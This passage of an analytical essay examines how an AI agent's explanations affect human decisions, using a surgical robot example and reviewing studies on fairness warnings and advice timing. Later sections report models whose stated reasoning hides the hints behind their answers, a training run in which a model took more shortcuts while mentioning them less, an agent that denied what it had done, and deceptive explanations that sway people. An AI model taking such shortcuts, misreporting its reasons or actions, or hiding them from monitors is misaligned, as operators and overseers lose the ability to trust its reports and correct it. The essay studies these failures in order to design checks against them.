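An agent could state a verdict and warn that it may be biased. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 lay people in the United States, who decided whether to grant parole. The researchers built the cases from real criminal records and assigned each record to a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, so neither ethnicity nor sex predicted who would reoffend.

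Each participant made 8 decisions without advice, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart that showed how biased the AI was and against which ethnic group. The order of the three conditions varied. The recommendations were simulated so that they favoured neither ethnic group and were right half of the time. The charts were also simulated and used random numbers, and half showed high bias.

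Daish and colleagues measured bias mainly as the gap in each participant's accuracy between one group and the other. The gap between ethnic groups averaged 26.6 percentage points without advice, 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with advice and the chart. The fall from 26.6 to 11.1 was statistically significant, as were the changes in most other measures of bias. The researchers describe the improvement over balanced advice alone as marginal. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

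The falling gap may have little to do with the chart or the advice. The measure is the size of the gap, whichever group it favours, so chance errors always count as bias, and they add more to the gap when someone makes fewer decisions. Suppose a participant treats both groups alike and is right 60% of the time. With four people from each group, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 27 points. The table compares the reported gaps with what chance would produce in each condition.

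| Condition | Decisions | Reported gap between ethnic groups | Gap expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 | 26.6 points | about 27 points |
| Advice | 16 | 16.7 points | about 19 points |
| Advice and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | about 14 points |

The gaps between men and women follow the same pattern, at 24.5, 17.2 and 11.0 points. Daish and colleagues report that, in a simulation they ran beforehand, the different numbers of decisions did not significantly affect the results, but this simple calculation suggests that they did. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle this. For now, the experiment is weak evidence that such warnings make people fairer.

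The results on reliance don't depend on the number of decisions in the same way. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of decisions without the chart and 56.6% with it, not a significant difference. They partly understood the chart's warning, correctly identifying the amount of bias about 65% of the time and its direction about 60% of the time. The chart also lowered the system's average usability rating from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100.

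Because the warnings were random, heeding them could not have improved anyone's decisions. A true warning might work better, especially if it included advice on what to do about the bias. A surgeon can do more with "This system recommends repair too often for patients under 50" than with a chart of the system's overall fairness.

### Before or after the first judgement

An agent can also wait for the operator to reach a view before it gives its own. Le and colleagues review research on this order and the reverse. People who see an AI's recommendation first decide faster and feel more confident, but they tend to stick to the recommendation. People who answer first rely less on wrong advice. Experts who answer first may also ignore good advice, as radiologists did in studies where the AI was more accurate than they were. One experiment found no significant difference in accuracy between the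 two orders.

Miller reviews experiments that made people engage with a decision, for instance by having them answer before they saw the AI's recommendation. These methods slightly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations but did not significantly improve overall performance. Participants also liked them least.

Advice can still influence people who have already given their own answer. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) asked 32 physicians to use patient records to estimate 59 critically ill patients' chances of survival, and then showed them an AI system's estimate. LISAvienna reports that the advice shifted the physicians' estimates by about 30% on average. Some of that shift may have been sensible, since a good forecast should change a doctor's estimate. In *How large language model-powered conversational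 agents influence decision making*, a study of 49 lay people judging how urgently a patient needed care, less confident participants changed their first answers more after receiving advice from a language model.

A surgeon's first judgement is of little use if it comes before the relevant facts, because the instinct to repair may persist even after the surgeon learns them. It seems better for the robot to give the facts on both sides, let the surgeon state a provisional choice, and only then offer any verdict of its own. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists that supports testing a provisional choice. Trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better.

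The robot could therefore respond to the surgeon's provisional choice, whatever it is, with the best case against it. It would remind a surgeon who proposed a repair of the patient's refusal, and tell one who proposed leaving the damage alone that the patient set the limit three years ago and may die. This would help the surgeon test the choice without revealing what the robot prefers. If there is no time for this, the robot should report only the likely breach.

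Asking surgeons for a provisional choice also creates a record of how often the robot's verdict changes their minds. If they nearly always switch to the robot's answer, the hospital has reason to suspect they are no longer judging for themselves. But the record could discourage surgeons from overruling the robot, much as requiring reasons only for overrides would.

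## Whether the agent's account is true

A surgeon can weigh both options carefully, test a provisional choice against the best objection to it, and still decide badly because the robot's account was false or misleading. The account could be wrong about the world or about the robot's own reasons, or it could mislead as a whole even though every sentence is true. Any of these can happen without an intention to deceive.

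### Three ways to mislead a surgeon

Suppose the robot reports that the patient refused life with permanent dependence, but the person who refused was another patient with the same name. The surgeon doesn't repair the damage, and a patient who wanted the repair dies. The surgeon's moral reasoning was sound, but it was based on false information. A commander's reasoning would also have been based on false information if the record of the school in Minab was out of date.

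Now suppose that the refusal is genuine and the robot says its 70% forecast rests on today's scan, when it depends mostly on the patient's age. The surgeon examines the scan, finds it sharp, and trusts the forecast more. This check is worthless because the robot pointed the surgeon to the wrong evidence. A surgeon who knew that the forecast depended mostly on age might trust it less for an unusually fit patient. A false account of the robot's reasons distorts the surgeon's judgement of how much to rely on the robot, even if the forecast is right. Such an account does most harm when the robot recommends something or has already ruled out an option.

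In a third version, the robot correctly reports that three years ago the patient refused life with permanent dependence, and that 70% of such repairs lead to it. It leaves out that last month the patient told a nurse they would now accept dependence to see a grandchild grow up. Every sentence the surgeon checks will be correct. Choosing which facts to report is also a kind of framing, but here it leaves the surgeon falsely believing that the refusal still stands.

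The surgeon may be unable to detect any of these failures, because a true and complete message would look the same. The surgeon might notice an error about something in plain view, such as the bleeding. But the robot searched the records and calculated the forecast, and even the surgeon's picture of the tissue may come from the robot's camera. A surgeon who has never talked to the patient may have no other source.

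### Whether models state their real reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A common test adds a misleading hint to a question, such as a statement that a professor favours a certain option. If the model then chooses that option, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

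*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so a detailed account is not necessarily faithful. Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Individual models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates that differed by up to 13 percentage points.

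Operators usually see a model's answer and not the reasoning behind it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), the comparison covers 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed an influence that the reasoning mentioned. The share ranged from 19.6% for the most open model to 94.7% for the least open. Models were fairly open about following a professor's opinion, but when the hint was information they should not have had, such as a leaked answer, they mentioned it only in their reasoning in 62.7% of cases.

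These figures may exaggerate the gap. Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, including "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which could easily appear by chance in reasoning thousands of words long. The hints were also planted to mislead, so a robot explaining an ordinary medical forecast might do better or worse.

Other researchers test whether the answer depends on the stated steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that general-purpose models needed fewer than 18% of their steps in tests of sentiment and mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason, needed 74–88% of its steps on five of six tasks but only 24% on medical questions. An unnecessary step can still be true, because a model may settle on an answer immediately and then give a sound justification for it. That justification could be enough for a surgeon who wants to know the reasons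 for and against a repair, but not for one who wants to know where the 70% came from.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it, though it also cites work showing that models can go on writing long after they have fixed on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect. So stated reasons are some evidence of how a model reached its answer, but a hospital would have to test its own robot to know how good that evidence is.

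### When training hides the evidence

Training can make a model's account less honest without making its behaviour better. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a high score without properly doing the task.

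*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent.

If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the beginning. The number the model took silently would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small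 and Google did not use it for a released model, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the change.

A hospital could make the same mistake by penalising a robot whenever it disclosed a weak forecast in an explanation. The robot might then disclose fewer weak forecasts but make just as many. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

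An agent may also misreport its actions as well as its reasons: OpenAI has described an agent that falsely denied what it had done.

### How false explanations change beliefs

Even a bad explanation can make a false claim more convincing. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw feedback from an AI system, which was sometimes wrong, and could revise their ratings. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an older, less capable language model.

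For news headlines, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.3 and 0.7 points. The researchers call these explanations deceptive because they present false headlines as true or true ones as false. GPT-3 wrote them by completing phrases such as "This is true because". A robot that was mistaken rather than lying could write much the same text, so the results are relevant to factual errors as well as to lies.

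Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison in advance, and it may not mean that falsehood is more persuasive. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. The comparison between labels with and without explanations is stronger evidence because both groups received the same wrong verdict.

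People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it more after reading a deceptive explanation. This is a little worrying for surgeons, although rating one's own knowledge of the news is very different from having medical training. Trust in AI made people more susceptible to wrong labels but did not significantly change the added effect of an explanation.

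Participants were less likely to believe a false headline when the explanation did not logically support it. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. Such training would not have helped in the case of the wrong patient's refusal, because the argument was valid: the patient refused dependence, the repair would probably cause it, and so the repair would probably go against the patient's decision. The surgeon needs a way to check the first premise.

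### What the operator needs in order to check

The easiest addition is a source and date for every factual claim, such as "refused life with permanent dependence (clinic letter, March 2023)". But a model that writes both the message and the citation could get both wrong. A separate, much simpler program could copy the patient's name, the date and the original sentence from the record and display them beside the robot's summary. The surgeon might then notice the wrong date of birth. Adding references alone could backfire. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that misleading explanations were most dangerous when they resembled expert communication, with citations or statistics.

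The robot has to state what is unknown in its message, because its sources cannot show what it left out. "No later statement found" could mean that the robot read every note and found nothing, read only the doctors' notes, or could not open the nurses' notes. A surgeon who reads "nurses' notes not searched" can ask the nurse in the room. If the message doesn't mention the nurses' notes, the surgeon will probably assume they contain nothing important.

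Such marks work only for gaps that the robot's designers thought to track, and surgeons would stop reading them if there were too many. The robot should show only the few marks that could change the decision, such as one showing whether the patient has spoken about the limit since setting it. Each mark must also come from an actual search, because if a language model simply writes "all notes reviewed", someone has to check that claim too.

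A second account helps if it is independent. If the robot misreports one wish in 50 and a nurse who reads the original record catches nine in ten of these errors, only one wish in 500 reaches the surgeon wrong. If the nurse reads only the robot's summary, the rate stays at one in 50, however carefully the nurse reads. Two models that learned from similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A second reader should search the records without seeing the robot's message, and look especially for evidence against it.

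No patient record contains the robot's reasons, so they have to be checked another way. Engineers can change one input and see whether the forecast changes. If changing the scan makes no difference but adding ten years to the patient's age does, the robot's statement that it relied on the scan is false. A monitoring program could also read the model's private reasoning, which in Young's comparison often mentioned an influence that the answer left out. But in 11.8% of cases neither mentioned it, and Google's training run shows how easily developers can lose this source of evidence.

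*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting unfaithful reasoning from inside a model. The method translates the calculations in the model's successive layers into words, then trains a classifier to recognise from these traces where the stated reasoning becomes unfaithful. The traces do not depend on what the model writes, but producing them requires access to its internal calculations, which a hospital using an outside company's model may not have. The classifier can also make mistakes.

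Reviewers can later catch errors that nobody had time to check for during the operation. If the robot misreports one wish in 50, a random sample of 100 messages has about an 87% chance of including at least one error. The reviewers should choose cases at random, because investigating only the operations that ended badly would miss false accounts that did no harm. They also need the complete record, because checking a message only against the sources it cites would not reveal what it left out.

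Forecasts are harder to review. When a surgeon leaves damage unrepaired because of a predicted 70% risk, nobody finds out whether that patient would have become dependent. If surgeons act on the forecasts, they make repairs mainly in patients with lower predicted risks, so the hospital learns least about the accuracy of the forecasts that led surgeons not to repair. To check those, it may have to rely on patients treated before it introduced the robot, or on those whose surgeons overrode the robot.

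### When checking takes too long

One objection is that all this checking takes up the time the explanation was meant to save. A surgeon who had to verify every statement might as well read the patient's record without the robot's help.

This reply underestimates how much easier it is to check a claim than to find it. The robot may have searched 600 pages to find one sentence, and the surgeon can read that sentence in a few seconds. But the reply is right about omissions, because confirming that nothing in the 600 pages contradicts the sentence means searching them all again, and a surgeon cannot do that during an operation.

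People other than the surgeon can do most of the checking before the operation. Engineers can test how accurate the robot's forecasts are before the hospital buys it. On the morning of the operation, a nurse can confirm the patient's limit and its date, and ask whether the patient still holds to it. The only things left unchecked are changes that nobody recorded and facts that arise during the operation, such as the new forecast.

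Whether the surgeon should check anything during the operation depends on how often the robot is wrong. On the earlier invented scale, each second of delay does 0.001 units of harm, so if looking at the original sentence takes 4 seconds, it does 0.004 units of harm. Suppose acting on a misreported wish is 0.3 units worse than acting on the real one. If the robot misreports one wish in 50, the expected benefit of checking is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, which is more than the harm from the delay. If it misreports one in 100, the benefit is only 0.003, and the surgeon should not check. This assumes that the surgeon would otherwise act on the error and that looking always reveals it. The 0.3 involves a moral judgement, like the 0.2 in the earlier example.

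The surgeon can't estimate the error rate from a single message, so the decision to skip a check depends on the hospital's review of many earlier messages. Without such a review, "there was no time to check" explains why the surgeon trusted the robot but doesn't show that the trust was reasonable. In an emergency, the surgeon may have no choice but to trust it anyway.
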